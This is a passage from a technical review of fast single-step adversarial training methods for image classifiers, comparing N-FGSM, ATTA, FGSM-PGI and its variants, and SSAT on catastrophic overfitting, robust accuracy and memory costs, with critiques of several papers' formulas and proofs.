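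On ImageNet at ε = 6/255, N-FGSM reached 17.12% robust accuracy, compared with 16.49% for RS-FGSM and 0.08% for FGSM. De Jorge and colleagues changed N-FGSM's default settings for this test, halving the noise to k = ε and shortening the step to 4/255, two thirds of ε.

They also changed the learning-rate schedule, after finding a better one by accident while debugging. The original schedule, from Wong and colleagues, raises the learning rate to 0.4 during the first epoch and lowers it gradually to 0.04 over the next five. The new schedule lowers the rate to 0.04 immediately after the first epoch and keeps it there for five epochs. This change improved N-FGSM at 4/255 and 6/255 but did not help FGSM or RS-FGSM.

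N-FGSM's lead of 0.63 points over RS-FGSM is too small to mean much after this extra tuning, especially since the group gives no standard deviations for ImageNet. At 2/255, plain FGSM scored slightly higher than N-FGSM, at 38.21% against 38.07%. N-FGSM's advantage over FGSM at larger budgets is better established. In *Efficient Local Linearity Regularization to Overcome Catastrophic Overfitting*, Abad Rocamora, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained ResNet50 on ImageNet at 8/255. N-FGSM averaged 13.32%, while FGSM averaged 5.23% and varied widely between runs.

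### The four exceptions

On the small-image datasets, de Jorge and colleagues changed the defaults in these cases:

| Network | Dataset and budget | Change | N-FGSM, robust | PGD-10 training, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PreActResNet18 | SVHN, 12/255 | k = 3ε | 26.13% | 37.65% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | CIFAR-10, 16/255 | k = 4ε | 25.01% | 32.50% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | SVHN, 10/255 | α = 8/255 | 30.47% | 44.59% |
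| WideResNet-28-10 | SVHN, 12/255 | α = 8/255 | 22.43% | 37.64% |

Widening the noise this far reduces accuracy. With k = 4ε at 16/255, the noise alone can shift a pixel by 64 levels, a quarter of the brightness scale. WideResNet's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 67.82% at 14/255 to 56.73% at 16/255, while PreActResNet18, which kept the default noise, lost only four points. PreActResNet18 was also more robust at 16/255, with 27.67% robust accuracy against 25.01% for the larger WideResNet, although WideResNet had been ahead at 8/255.

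There is no obvious simple rule for choosing the settings when the defaults fail. Both networks failed with the defaults on SVHN at 12/255, but more noise fixed the problem for PreActResNet18, whereas a shorter step worked better for WideResNet. On a new dataset or network, k = 2ε is therefore a first guess that should be checked by measuring robust accuracy under PGD. The code released by de Jorge and colleagues includes a script with the settings for every dataset, network and budget in the original experiments.

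N-FGSM is still easier to tune than GradAlign, whose regularization weight changes with every budget. For WideResNet on CIFAR-100, GradAlign's published weights led to collapse at budgets from 6/255 to 12/255, so De Jorge and colleagues had to use the weight meant for the next larger budget. On SVHN, they found no competitive GradAlign setting for this network at 6/255 or above. Some or all of the runs produced a network that gave nearly every image the same label.

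### Longer training

Most of these results come from short training runs. *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020) studied a longer schedule in which the learning rate stays high and then drops in steps. RS-FGSM with its recommended step of 10/255 eventually collapsed. A step of 7/255 prevented the collapse, but robust overfitting remained.

De Jorge and colleagues trained N-FGSM on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 with this schedule, which usually lasts 200 epochs. Robust accuracy fell from 48.48% at the best checkpoint to 36.56% at the end of training, while clean accuracy rose from 80.80% to 83.18%. This decline in robust accuracy is robust overfitting, and GradAlign's was almost identical, from 47.86% to 36.17%. They also checked the whole training curve in case the network had collapsed and recovered, and found no collapse. Lin, Yu and Liu (2024), in *Eliminating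 Catastrophic Overfitting Via Abnormal Adversarial Examples Regularization*, obtained a similar final accuracy of 36.98% for N-FGSM over 200 epochs, whereas RS-FGSM ended at 0.00%.

At this budget there is little reason to train for so long. The best checkpoint is only 0.36 points better than the final network of the 30-epoch schedule, and finding it requires measuring robust accuracy throughout training.

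### Later reports of collapse

De Jorge and colleagues wrote in their abstract that N-FGSM "does not suffer from CO" (catastrophic overfitting). They also tried two larger budgets on CIFAR-10 and found no collapse, with robust accuracy of 20.62% at 20/255 and 15.30% at 24/255. The claim held in their experiments once they adjusted the settings, but it does not hold in general.

Three later groups found collapses: Lin and colleagues, Abad Rocamora and colleagues, and De Palma, Durand and colleagues (*On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness*, 2024). In the table, CNN-7 is a plain seven-layer convolutional network, and "collapse" marks results that the group plotted without giving exact figures.

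| Group | Dataset | Network | Epochs | Budget | N-FGSM's robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abad Rocamora and colleagues | SVHN | PreActResNet18 | 200 | 8/255 and above | collapse |
| Abad Rocamora and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | PreActResNet18 | 200 | 18/255 and above | collapse |
| Abad Rocamora and colleagues | CIFAR-100 | PreActResNet18 | 30 | above 18/255 | collapse |
| Abad Rocamora and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | WideResNet-28-10 | 30 | 26/255 | 3.31% (AutoAttack) |
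| Abad Rocamora and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | WideResNet-28-10 | 200 | 26/255 | 0.00% (PGD-20) |
| De Palma and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | CNN-7 | 160 | 16/255 | 7.13% (AutoAttack) |
| De Palma and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | CNN-7 | 160 | 24/255 | 0.23% (AutoAttack) |
| De Palma and colleagues | CIFAR-100 | CNN-7 | 160 | 24/255 | 0.02% (AutoAttack) |
| Lin and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | PreActResNet18 | 30 | 32/255 | 8.30% (PGD-50-10) |
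| Lin and colleagues | CIFAR-100 | PreActResNet18 | 30 | 32/255 | 0.00% (PGD-50-10) |

The collapses at the largest budgets matter least, because robust accuracy there is low even without them. Abad Rocamora and colleagues found that when PreActResNet18 did not collapse at 26/255, N-FGSM still reached only 10.96% under AutoAttack. A network that gives every CIFAR-10 image the same label gets 10% under any attack. Lin and colleagues measured 16.10% under PGD at 32/255 for a network trained with 20-step PGD. De Jorge and colleagues had already argued that performance at 16/255 is too poor for most applications.

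The SVHN result is more serious, because 8/255 is a common budget and N-FGSM keeps 45.63% there after 15 epochs. The collapse of CNN-7 at 16/255 also falls within the original range of budgets. N-FGSM averaged 7.13% over five runs, with a 95% confidence interval of more than 11 points either way, so some runs collapsed and others did not. PGD-10 training reached 21.13% in the same setting. The collapse occurred even though De Palma and colleagues raised the budget gradually from zero over the first 80 epochs.

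Training length affects whether N-FGSM collapses, even when the budget and network stay the same. On CIFAR-10 at 18/255, PreActResNet18 did not collapse in the 30-epoch schedule but did around epoch 30 of the 200-epoch one. Abad Rocamora and colleagues used a different 200-epoch schedule, which lowers the learning rate smoothly, and saw the collapse only at about epoch 150. They also trained for 1,000 epochs at three large budgets, where N-FGSM repeatedly lost and regained its robust accuracy within a few epochs. Measuring only the final network could therefore miss a collapse.

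The groups disagree about PreActResNet18 on CIFAR-10 with the 30-epoch schedule. De Jorge's and Abad Rocamora's groups found no collapse at 20/255 or 24/255, while De Palma and colleagues found N-FGSM unstable at both budgets. De Palma's group ran five seeds, compared with three in the other two studies, so it had a better chance of seeing an occasional failure. In its 30-epoch runs on CIFAR-10 at 24/255, N-FGSM also collapsed on CNN-7 but not on a five-layer version of that network. The budget at which N-FGSM collapses therefore still depends on the network, as it does for FGSM and RS-FGSM, but it is usually larger.

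All three groups were proposing their own regularizers, so they had good reason to look for settings in which N-FGSM fails. Lin's and Abad Rocamora's groups ran existing methods with their recommended settings. De Jorge and colleagues' remedies, adding more noise or shortening the step, might have prevented some of the collapses.

### Adding a regularizer

N-FGSM changes only the training images, so it can be combined with an extra term in the loss. De Jorge and colleagues tried two such terms, from the GAT and NuAT methods of Sriramanan and colleagues. GAT penalises the squared difference between the network's outputs for an image and for a perturbed copy. NuAT collects these differences for a batch in a matrix and penalises its nuclear norm, the sum of its singular values. Both methods originally used a version of RS-FGSM to generate the training images. The table gives results on CIFAR-10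 under PGD-50-10.

| Method | 8/255, clean | 8/255, robust | 12/255, robust | 16/255, clean | 16/255, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-FGSM | 80.58% | 48.12% | 36.43% | 63.18% | 27.67% |
| GAT | 76.75% | 50.98% | 14.93% | 82.17% | 1.25% |
| N-FGSM + GAT | 78.28% | 51.80% | 38.71% | 65.48% | 27.87% |
| NuAT | 73.22% | 50.10% | 17.54% | 80.10% | 3.29% |
| N-FGSM + NuAT | 74.61% | 51.12% | 38.24% | 52.79% | 29.19% |

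On their own, GAT and NuAT lose most of their robustness at the larger perturbation budgets, but they don't when they use N-FGSM's training images. At 8/255, adding either the GAT or the NuAT term to N-FGSM raises robust accuracy by at least three points, to the level of PGD-10 training, but lowers clean accuracy somewhat. At 16/255, GAT adds only 0.2 points of robust accuracy, while NuAT adds 1.5 but lowers clean accuracy by more than ten. De Jorge and colleagues did not report AutoAttack results for these combinations, and the gains could be smaller under stronger attacks.

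ELLE, a later regularizer by Abad Rocamora and colleagues, aims to prevent collapse by keeping the loss close to linear. It evaluates the loss at two random points in the box and at a third point on the line between them, then penalises the squared difference between the third loss and the value a linear loss would have there. Unlike GradAlign, it needs no gradient of a gradient, and it lengthened FGSM training only from 5.06 to 6.29 minutes. An adaptive version, ELLE-A, applies the full penalty when this squared difference jumps well above its running average, then gradually reduces the penalty. With WideResNet at 26/255, adding ELLE-A to N-FGSM raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 3.31% to 12.22%. With PreActResNet18 at 8/255, where N-FGSM is stable, it made almost no difference (45.05% against 44.81%).

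Lin and colleagues focus on training images whose loss falls after the attack step, which is meant to raise it. A few such images appear before a collapse, and their number rises sharply during it. Penalising both the number of these images and the changes in the network's outputs on them raised N-FGSM's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 32/255 from 8.30% to 12.97% and added about 2% to training time. ForwAbs, by De Palma and colleagues, runs one extra forward pass with the absolute values of the weights to bound how far the outputs could move within the perturbation budget. Penalising this bound raised CNN-7's accuracy at 16/255 from 7.13% to 17.61%, close to the 18.19% reached by 5-step PGD training.

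Some regularizers make N-FGSM less stable. Lin and colleagues combined it with TRADES, a method from multi-step training that optimizes accuracy on clean images while penalizing changes in the prediction under attack. With a penalty weight of 1, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 16/255 fell from 27.14% to 0.12%. With a weight of 6, it was 26.13%, but the network collapsed at 32/255. Adversarial logit pairing, which penalizes differences between the outputs for clean and attacked images, gave similar results at 16/255, with robust accuracy of 0.32% at a weight of 0.5 and 23.46% at a weight of 1.

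## Starting the step from earlier adversarial perturbations

N-FGSM starts its gradient step from random noise. A second group of methods starts from a perturbation saved from an earlier attack, so the new step builds on the old one without computing extra gradients.

Jia and colleagues arrived at this idea by tracking how often the training attack still fooled the network. In their 110-epoch runs on CIFAR-10, the success rates of FGSM and RS-FGSM dropped sharply just as robust accuracy under PGD collapsed. Two-step PGD training did not collapse, and some of its attacks still succeeded at the end. A two-step attack is in effect FGSM started from the result of another FGSM step, so Jia and colleagues concluded that an adversarial start could prevent the collapse. But the first step requires an extra gradient computation, so they looked for a starting perturbation that was already available.

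The falling success rate partly restates the collapse, because a collapsed network classifies nearly all FGSM images correctly. In *Improving Fast Adversarial Training Paradigm*, Gui, Jiang and colleagues (2024) found that the attack can even correct the network's errors. When their RS-FGSM run collapsed at epoch 91, most of the clean training images that the network misclassified were classified correctly after the attack.

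Gui and colleagues also tested whether weak attacks cause the collapse, by leaving some attacked images out of RS-FGSM training. With all images included, final accuracy under PGD-10 was 1.23%. Leaving out images with a loss below 1, on which the attack had done little, raised it to 44.49%, as expected from Jia and colleagues' explanation. But leaving out only the images with a loss above 4.5, about 1% of the training set, raised it to 43.71%, so weak attacks cannot be the whole explanation. A second attack step does not always prevent collapse either, since some of de Jorge and colleagues' PGD-2 runs failed.

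### Reusing the last epoch's perturbation

Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Adversarial Training with Transferable Adversarial Examples*, had already proposed starting attacks from earlier adversarial perturbations, but to save time rather than to prevent collapse. Their method, ATTA, relies on the network changing little from one epoch to the next. They attacked saved copies of a network from the three previous epochs and tested the resulting images on the current one. The ratios between the attack's effects on the old and new networks, measured by errors and by loss, both stayed above 0.93, where 1 means an equal effect. The ratios were lower for networks trained from other random seeds.

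For each image, ATTA keeps the final perturbation from the last epoch and takes one more step from there:

δ_new = Π[ δ_old + α · sign(∇ₓ L(f(x + δ_old), y)) ]

Here Π is the projection, and δ_old serves as the initialization η. The attack grows stronger over the epochs, although each adds only one step. On CIFAR-10, one step in each of ten epochs reached the same loss as 12 ordinary PGD steps. On MNIST, 40 epochs matched 35 ordinary steps.

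The step can therefore be short. On CIFAR-10, Zheng and colleagues used a step of about 4/255 for a budget of about 8/255. A pixel's perturbation that starts near zero then reaches the limit in two epochs if the gradient keeps its sign. If the sign later reverses, the perturbation needs four epochs to reach the opposite limit, so an outdated start can persist for several epochs. This is a problem early in training, when the weights change quickly, so on CIFAR-10 ATTA discards the stored perturbations every ten epochs and starts again from small random noise.

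Reusing perturbations also works better when the attack's target stays the same. In TRADES, the attack normally pushes the network's output away from its output for the clean image, which changes during training. Zheng and colleagues used the correct label instead, which stays fixed, and accuracy under PGD-20 rose from 52.08% to 54.50%.

With WideResNet-34-10, a large network, ATTA reached 50.96% accuracy under PGD-20 after 134 minutes of training. Ordinary 10-step training took 2,027 minutes and reached 47.07%. Reusing perturbations explains only part of this fifteenfold speed-up. Ordinary one-step training computes as many gradients per batch as ATTA but took 435 minutes in the same comparison, so differences in the training schedule or the code must account for a factor of about three.

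ATTA can still collapse if its step is too long. When Huang and colleagues lengthened the step, robust accuracy first rose and then fell to nearly 0%. With a step of 4/255 at a budget of 8/255, ATTA reached 46.84% robust accuracy under AutoAttack on WideResNet-28-10, a network on which RS-FGSM collapsed. Short steps can prevent collapse even without reusing earlier perturbations, so the short step may explain much of ATTA's stability. If so, reuse matters mainly because it makes a short-step attack strong enough to train on. Huang and colleagues then adapted ATTA's step size to each image.

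### Following random crops and flips

Training programs for CIFAR-10 usually add a border of four pixels to each image, cut out a random 32 × 32 window and mirror half of the results. An image therefore appears in a slightly different position in each epoch, and a stored perturbation no longer lines up with it. Zheng and colleagues solve this with what they call inverse data augmentation:

1. Store the perturbation for the whole padded image, which measures 40 × 40 pixels.
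2. Choose a random crop and flip, and apply them to both the image and its perturbation.
3. Take the gradient step, keeping the result within ε of the clean crop.
4. Undo the flip and write the new perturbation back to its place in the padded image.

They compared this with two simpler options, again using WideResNet-34-10.

| Treatment of crops and flips | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD-20 |
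|---|---|---|
| No crops or flips | 82.53% | 41.64% |
| Crops and flips, perturbation not moved | 91.65% | 42.55% |
| Crops and flips, perturbation moved with the image | 85.71% | 50.96% |

Moving the perturbation with the image raises robust accuracy by more than eight points. The high clean accuracy in the second row suggests that misaligned perturbations weakened the attack. ATTA is especially sensitive to misalignment because its step covers only half the perturbation budget, and the starting perturbation has to supply the rest.

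### Three places to take the start from

Jia and colleagues tested three versions of their method, FGSM-PGI (prior-guided initialization). FGSM-BP starts from the previous batch's perturbations, which belong to other images because each batch is a random sample. FGSM-EP starts from the same image's perturbation in the previous epoch, so its update is the same as ATTA's.

FGSM-MEP is meant to use gradients from all earlier epochs. For each image it keeps a starting perturbation η and a running sum of gradient signs g. In epoch t, the training program goes through four steps:

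1. Compute the gradient sign at the start: s = sign(∇ₓ L(f(x + η_t), y)).
2. Add it to the running sum, after shrinking the old sum: g_{t+1} = μ · g_t + s.
3. Build the perturbation used for training: δ = Π[ η_t + α · s ].
4. Build the start for the next epoch: η_{t+1} = Π[ η_t + α · sign(g_{t+1}) ].

The training image thus uses only the current gradient, while the next starting perturbation is also supposed to reflect earlier gradients. Jia and colleagues set the decay factor μ to 0.3.

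With this setting, the equations as printed make MEP identical to EP. Every entry of s is +1 or −1 (apart from exact zeros), so the running sum can never exceed 1 + 0.3 + 0.09 + …, or about 1.43, in size. Multiplied by 0.3, it contributes at most 0.43, which is too small to change the sign of a new entry of size 1. The sign of g_{t+1} therefore always equals s, and the next start is the perturbation just used. Past gradients could change the sign only if μ were above 0.5. Yet MEP scored higher than EP on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. This step is worth checking when reimplementing MEP, because either the experiments accumulated gradients in some other way, for example before taking their signs, or the differences are due to chance.

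### How much comes from the start

FGSM-PGI also adds a term to the training loss:

λ · ‖ f(x + δ) − f(x + η) ‖²

This consistency regularizer penalises differences between the network's outputs before and after the gradient step. Jia and colleagues set its weight, λ, to 10. The regularizer lengthens training on CIFAR-10 from 51 to 73 minutes, whereas starting the step from earlier perturbations adds no extra computation.

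Their ablation tests the two components separately. The table shows accuracy under AutoAttack for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, first for the best checkpoint and then for the last.

| Start | Without regularizer | With regularizer |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise (RS-FGSM) | 37.07% / 0.00% | 46.80% / 46.80% |
| Previous batch (BP) | 43.30% / 42.08% | 47.47% / 47.17% |
| Previous epoch (EP) | 43.39% / 42.84% | 47.94% / 46.83% |
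| Gradient momentum (MEP) | 43.99% / 43.26% | 49.00% / 49.00% |

Either an adversarial start or the regularizer is enough to prevent collapse in this setting. Training with any of the three adversarial starts runs for 110 epochs without collapsing when the regularizer is absent, and RS-FGSM doesn't collapse when it is added. The regularizer improves robust accuracy more, however. Adding it to RS-FGSM raises the best checkpoint's robust accuracy by 9.7 points, and then replacing the random start with MEP's adds only 2.2. For the final networks, EP's start adds only 0.03 points when the regularizer is used. Jia and colleagues give no standard deviations, so the ranking of the three starts is uncertain.

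MEP's initialization on its own performs about as well against AutoAttack as N-FGSM did with a similar network. N-FGSM needed only 30 epochs and no stored perturbations.

The regularizer lowers MEP's clean accuracy from 86.33% to 81.72%. It also raises the best checkpoint's robust accuracy by 7.5 points under PGD-50 but only 5.0 under AutoAttack, so PGD scores overstate the full method's robustness.

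BP's result is the most surprising because its perturbations come from unrelated images, yet without the regularizer it is only 0.1 points behind EP at the best checkpoint. A starting perturbation therefore does not have to match its image to prevent collapse. ATTA's misaligned perturbations gave much lower robust accuracy than its aligned ones, but did not reduce it to zero.

### The proposed bound on perturbation length

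Jia and colleagues also give a theoretical argument for their starting perturbations. They assume that the squared distance between the new perturbation and its start is at most ε². Under this assumption, they state in Proposition 1 that the new perturbation has an expected length of at most ε/√d, where d is the number of pixel values. They compare this with √(d/3) · ε for RS-FGSM and conclude that their attack converges faster.

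FGSM steps of a useful length do not generally meet this assumption. A sign step moves each of the d pixel values by α, so the squared distance before projection is dα², or dε² when α = ε. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, so at a budget of 8/255 the assumption would require α to be at most 8/√3072, or about 0.14 brightness levels. Projection shortens the movement of pixels already near the limit, but to meet the assumption it would have to cancel almost all of the step.

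Even if the assumption held, the conclusion would not follow, because a new perturbation can be close to its start and still be far from zero. If every pixel starts at its limit, the start is √d · ε long, or about 55ε. Any perturbation within a distance of ε from it is at least 54ε long, whereas the proposition's bound is only 0.018ε. A perturbation within that bound would change a typical pixel by less than 0.003 levels, and training on it would be practically the same as training on clean images.

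The proof has two further problems. In their supplement, Jia and colleagues bound the expected square of each pixel's perturbation by ε²/d. Summing this over d pixels gives ε², which bounds the perturbation's length by ε, not ε/√d. They also average over starting perturbations drawn uniformly between −ε and ε, which describes random noise rather than the result of an earlier attack.

The figure for RS-FGSM is wrong as well. Andriushchenko and Flammarion's formula gives √(d/3) · ε only for a step size of zero, when the perturbation is pure noise. RS-FGSM's usual step makes the perturbation about 1.5 times that length.

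The proposition therefore gives no reason to expect shorter perturbations. Reuse may well make them longer, because a pixel whose gradient keeps its sign moves to the limit and stays there. The bound does not support the claim of faster convergence either. A small gradient can indicate convergence in optimization, but FGSM uses only the gradient's sign. The argument shows at most that a very short step ends close to where it started, so the case for starting from earlier perturbations has to rest on experiments.

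### Storing a perturbation for every image

Storing a perturbation for each training image takes little computation but can take a lot of memory. At 32-bit precision, one buffer needs four bytes for every pixel value in the training set.

| Dataset | Training images | Values per image | Buffer for all images | Buffer for a batch of 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 3,072 | 0.6 GB | 1.6 MB |
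| Tiny ImageNet | 100,000 | 12,288 | 4.9 GB | 6.3 MB |
| ImageNet at 224 × 224 | 1.28 million | 150,528 | 770 GB | 77 MB |

MEP as published needs two such buffers, one for the start and one for the running sum. Storing padded images, as ATTA does, raises the CIFAR-10 figure to almost 1 GB. The memory needed is manageable for the smaller datasets but not for full-size ImageNet. Huang and colleagues point out that keeping the buffer on disk would slow training considerably, because of the constant reading and writing.

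Jia and colleagues used BP on ImageNet because it stores only one batch. With ResNet50 at 8/255, RS-FGSM ended with 0.00% accuracy under PGD-50 and BP with 14.33%. BP took 63.7 hours to train and RS-FGSM took 44.5. The regularizer caused the same 43% increase on CIFAR-10, so the BP run almost certainly included the regularizer. Because the regularizer also prevented catastrophic overfitting in RS-FGSM on CIFAR-10, the ImageNet result is weak evidence that starting from earlier perturbations helps.

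Huang and colleagues stored a perturbation for every ImageNet image, shrunk from 224 × 224 to 32 × 32 pixels, and enlarged it when the image next came up in training. Shrinking the perturbations reduces the buffer by a factor of 49, to about 16 GB. It loses fine detail but keeps much of the pattern, because neighbouring pixels tend to have similar perturbations. With ResNet-18 and a perturbation budget of 2/255, ATTA with shrunk perturbations reached 36.08% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 33.28% for RS-FGSM. This suggests that a coarse start can improve robustness, but it doesn't show that one prevents collapse, since RS-FGSM does not collapse at this small budget.

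### Later versions

Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Fast Adversarial Training with Prior-Guided Knowledge*, extended FGSM-PGI to a method called FGSM-PGK. Its first change is to weight each new gradient by the success of the attack:

Γ = 1 − (accuracy on attacked images) / (accuracy on clean images)

The running sum becomes g_{t+1} = μ · g_t + Γ · s. Unlike in the original equations, past gradients can now outweigh the current one. Suppose Γ has been 0.4 for many epochs and μ is still 0.3. The old sum then contributes up to 0.17, so it can determine the sign once Γ falls below that value. This happens when the attack is failing and the latest gradient is least reliable.

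Without the regularizer, the weighted start reached 44.92% accuracy under AutoAttack, about one percentage point more than MEP. With the regularizer, it reached 49.02%, nearly the same as MEP's 49.00%. Better starts seem to matter little when the regularizer is used.

FGSM-PGK's second change is to the weight average (EMA), a smoothed copy of the network's weights. Ordinary averaging did not protect RS-FGSM. The averaged network reached 45.15% at its best checkpoint but ended at 0.00%, because it kept taking in weights from the collapsed network. FGSM-PGK therefore raises the decay rate κ, normally 0.999, when the training attack becomes too weak, so that the average takes in less of the current weights. The attack's strength is measured by Λ, the accuracy on attacked images divided by the accuracy on clean images. If Λ reaches a threshold ν, the rate becomes κ · Λ/ν.

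With this rule, the averaged RS-FGSM network ended at 46.57%. The average does not feed back into training, so the rule does not stop the underlying network from collapsing. Like early stopping, it preserves a copy from before the collapse. The printed formula also needs a cap on the rate, because once Λ is slightly more than 0.1% above ν, the rate exceeds 1 and the update subtracts the current weights instead of adding them.

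FGSM-PGK reached 49.51% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 with the weighted start, the regularizer and the averaging combined. It also avoided catastrophic overfitting at perturbation budgets up to 16/255 with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

Two other groups tried to keep the benefit of an adversarial start while storing much less. In *Adversarial Initialization with Universal Adversarial Perturbation*, Pan, Li and Yao (2024) observed that random crops and flips cause a stored perturbation to be used on many versions of its image. They regard such a perturbation as a small-scale universal perturbation, one that makes the network misclassify many different inputs. If so, many images could share the same start. They tested a single perturbation for the whole dataset, one for each class, and one based on image features.

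Sharing starting perturbations between images makes the buffer far smaller. A single one for CIFAR-10 takes about 12 KB, and one for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes would take 0.6 GB instead of 770 GB. Pan and colleagues report a better balance of robustness, training time and memory on three datasets. Their interpretation may also explain why BP works, because BP updates the same set of perturbations on one batch after another, which should favour directions that harm many images.

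Gui and colleagues also store only one batch, after objecting that MEP requires loading the whole dataset into GPU memory. Their batch momentum method takes a full-length step from the stored start δ_{k−1} and then moves the start only part of the way toward the result:

δ = Π[ δ_{k−1} + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(f(x + δ_{k−1}), y)) ]

δ_k = ρ · δ_{k−1} + (1 − ρ) · δ

Here k is the batch number and ρ lies between 0 and 1. With ρ = 0, this is BP with a step of ε. If ρ is 0.5, the budget is 8/255 and a pixel's start is +8/255, a negative gradient moves the training perturbation to 0 but the next start only to +4/255. The start therefore depends less on any one batch, and components whose sign varies between successive images tend to cancel out.

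Gui and colleagues found that losses on attacked images stayed mostly between 1.5 and 3.0 throughout MEP training. In RS-FGSM training, more and more losses fell below 0.5 before the collapse. They designed batch momentum to keep losses steady, as MEP does, but with less memory. Their full method also softens the labels, penalises differences between the outputs for clean and attacked images, and gives less weight to images the network already classifies correctly. Its scores, like those of FGSM-PGI, therefore cannot be credited to the starting perturbation alone.

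## Choosing the step length by testing points along the way

In *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Single-step Adversarial Training*, Kim, Lee and Lee (2021) kept RS-FGSM's random start but changed how much of the finished perturbation the network trains on. For each image, their method tests several points between the clean image and the RS-FGSM image, and trains the network on the first one that it misclassifies.

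In later papers, Huang and colleagues call this method SSAT (stable single-step adversarial training), Jia and colleagues call it FGSM-CKPT, and de Jorge and colleagues list it as "Kim et al."

### A loss that peaks before the end of the step

Kim and colleagues found that after a collapse, the loss peaks partway along the FGSM direction and then falls, instead of rising all the way. The network correctly classifies the clean image and the fully perturbed image but misclassifies images in between, which they call decision boundary distortion. FGSM misses these errors because it tests only the fully perturbed image, whereas PGD takes small steps and can find them.

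Among the images that the network classifies correctly both before and after a full FGSM step, distortion is the share that it misclassifies at some shorter step in the same direction. The estimate uses 100 points per image.

In a 200-epoch RS-FGSM run on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, distortion appeared at epoch 22, just as PGD-7 accuracy on the training images fell sharply. Distortion disappeared around epoch 45 and accuracy recovered, but a second collapse at about epoch 71 was permanent. During the second collapse, the average PGD-7 perturbation became smaller, and the squared length of the gradient peaked at about 35 times its earlier value. PGD-2 training and TRADES, which are both multi-step methods, never showed distortion.

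Other groups saw similar patterns. *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) shows a distorted boundary in a network trained with FGSM. *Understanding and Increasing Efficiency of Frank-Wolfe Adversarial Training* (2020) used a different multi-step attack to monitor an FGSM run, and the attack's perturbations shrank as the network collapsed at about epoch 23.

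Distortion describes the collapse well, but that doesn't show that it causes the collapse. An image counts as distorted when the full FGSM step fails and a shorter one succeeds, so distortion will almost certainly rise when a network overfits to FGSM. Distortion can also be absent from a network with no robustness. In the appendix to their 2020 preprint, Kim and colleagues describe a GradAlign run on Tiny ImageNet that collapsed at epoch 67. By epoch 89, distortion was back to 0%, but accuracy under PGD-7 was still close to zero. The measure excludes images on which the full FGSM step succeeds, so it cannot detect this kind of failure.

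Kim and colleagues attribute catastrophic overfitting to the fixed length of the step, not its direction. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli's experiment is evidence that direction also matters, because their stretched perturbations all had the same length and only those closer to random noise avoided collapse.

### Finding the shortest error

For each image x, the training program goes through three steps:

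1. Compute the RS-FGSM perturbation δ.
2. Test the network at c evenly spaced points: x + δ/c, x + 2δ/c, and so on up to x + δ.
3. Train on the point with the shortest perturbation that causes an error. If none does, train on x + δ.

There is one exception. If the network is already wrong at the start, before any gradient step, the program trains on the clean image.

Suppose c = 3 and RS-FGSM would brighten one pixel by 6 levels. In the three test images, that pixel is brighter by 2, 4 and 6 levels. The table shows how the network's predictions determine the change used for training.

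| Start | One third | Two thirds | Full | Change to the pixel in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| correct | correct | correct | correct | +6 |
| correct | correct | wrong | correct | +4 |
| correct | correct | wrong | wrong | +4 |
| wrong | any | any | any | 0 |

In the first row, the network misclassifies none of the test points, so training proceeds exactly as in RS-FGSM. The second row shows the distorted case that the method is meant to fix. RS-FGSM would train on an image the network already classifies correctly, while the search finds the error at two thirds of the step length. The search can still miss errors, for example if the network misclassifies the image only at half the length, between two test points.

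The third row shows the method's main weakness. Here the attack works normally, and the full step probably causes a higher loss than the shorter one, but the program trains on the shorter one anyway. Kim and colleagues first say they want the length with the highest loss, but they then use the shortest length that causes an error. These lengths can differ greatly when the loss is nearly linear, because the loss is then highest at the full step.

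The printed algorithm needs correcting before anyone implements it. When no point causes an error, the text calls for the full perturbation, but the formula defaults to 1, which gives only 1/c of it. With three points, the formula as printed would never use more than a third of δ. The default should be c. The algorithm also omits the sign of the gradient and tests the noisy starting image, whereas the text mentions the clean one.

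Each test takes a forward pass but no gradient. De Jorge and colleagues put the computation for three points at 1.5 times that of RS-FGSM, the same as PGD-2 training. Kim and colleagues measured only 22% more training time than RS-FGSM, while Huang and colleagues measured almost three times as much with ResNet-18, so training time seems to depend heavily on the code.

### What the search gains and loses

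Kim and colleagues trained PreActResNet18 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 for 200 epochs, with three seeds, and tested the final networks.

| Training method | Clean | PGD-50-10 | AutoAttack | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RS-FGSM | 84.5% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 3.2 |
| Search, c = 2 | 86.8% | 32.5% | 30.9% | 3.5 |
| Search, c = 3 | 87.7% | 33.9% | 32.3% | 3.9 |
| Search, c = 4 | 87.8% | 33.7% | 32.2% | 4.4 |
| GradAlign | 83.9% | 31.7% | 30.9% | 13.6 |
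| PGD-2 | 86.6% | 36.0% | 34.8% | 4.5 |
| PGD-7 | 84.4% | 40.5% | 39.4% | 11.1 |

The search prevented the collapse and gave the highest clean accuracy in the table. With three points, it trained a model about as robust as GradAlign's in less than a third of the time. PGD-2 training took 0.6 hours longer than the search and gave slightly higher robust accuracy, but the difference in accuracy is smaller than the standard deviation of either result.

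Robust overfitting affects all these scores. The search reached nearly 100% accuracy under PGD-7 on the training images, but only about 34% under PGD-50-10 on the test images. Kim and colleagues present the training accuracy as a strength. The search also avoided collapse on Tiny ImageNet, where it reached 7.8% robust accuracy, compared with 10.3% for PGD-2 training and 0.0% for RS-FGSM.

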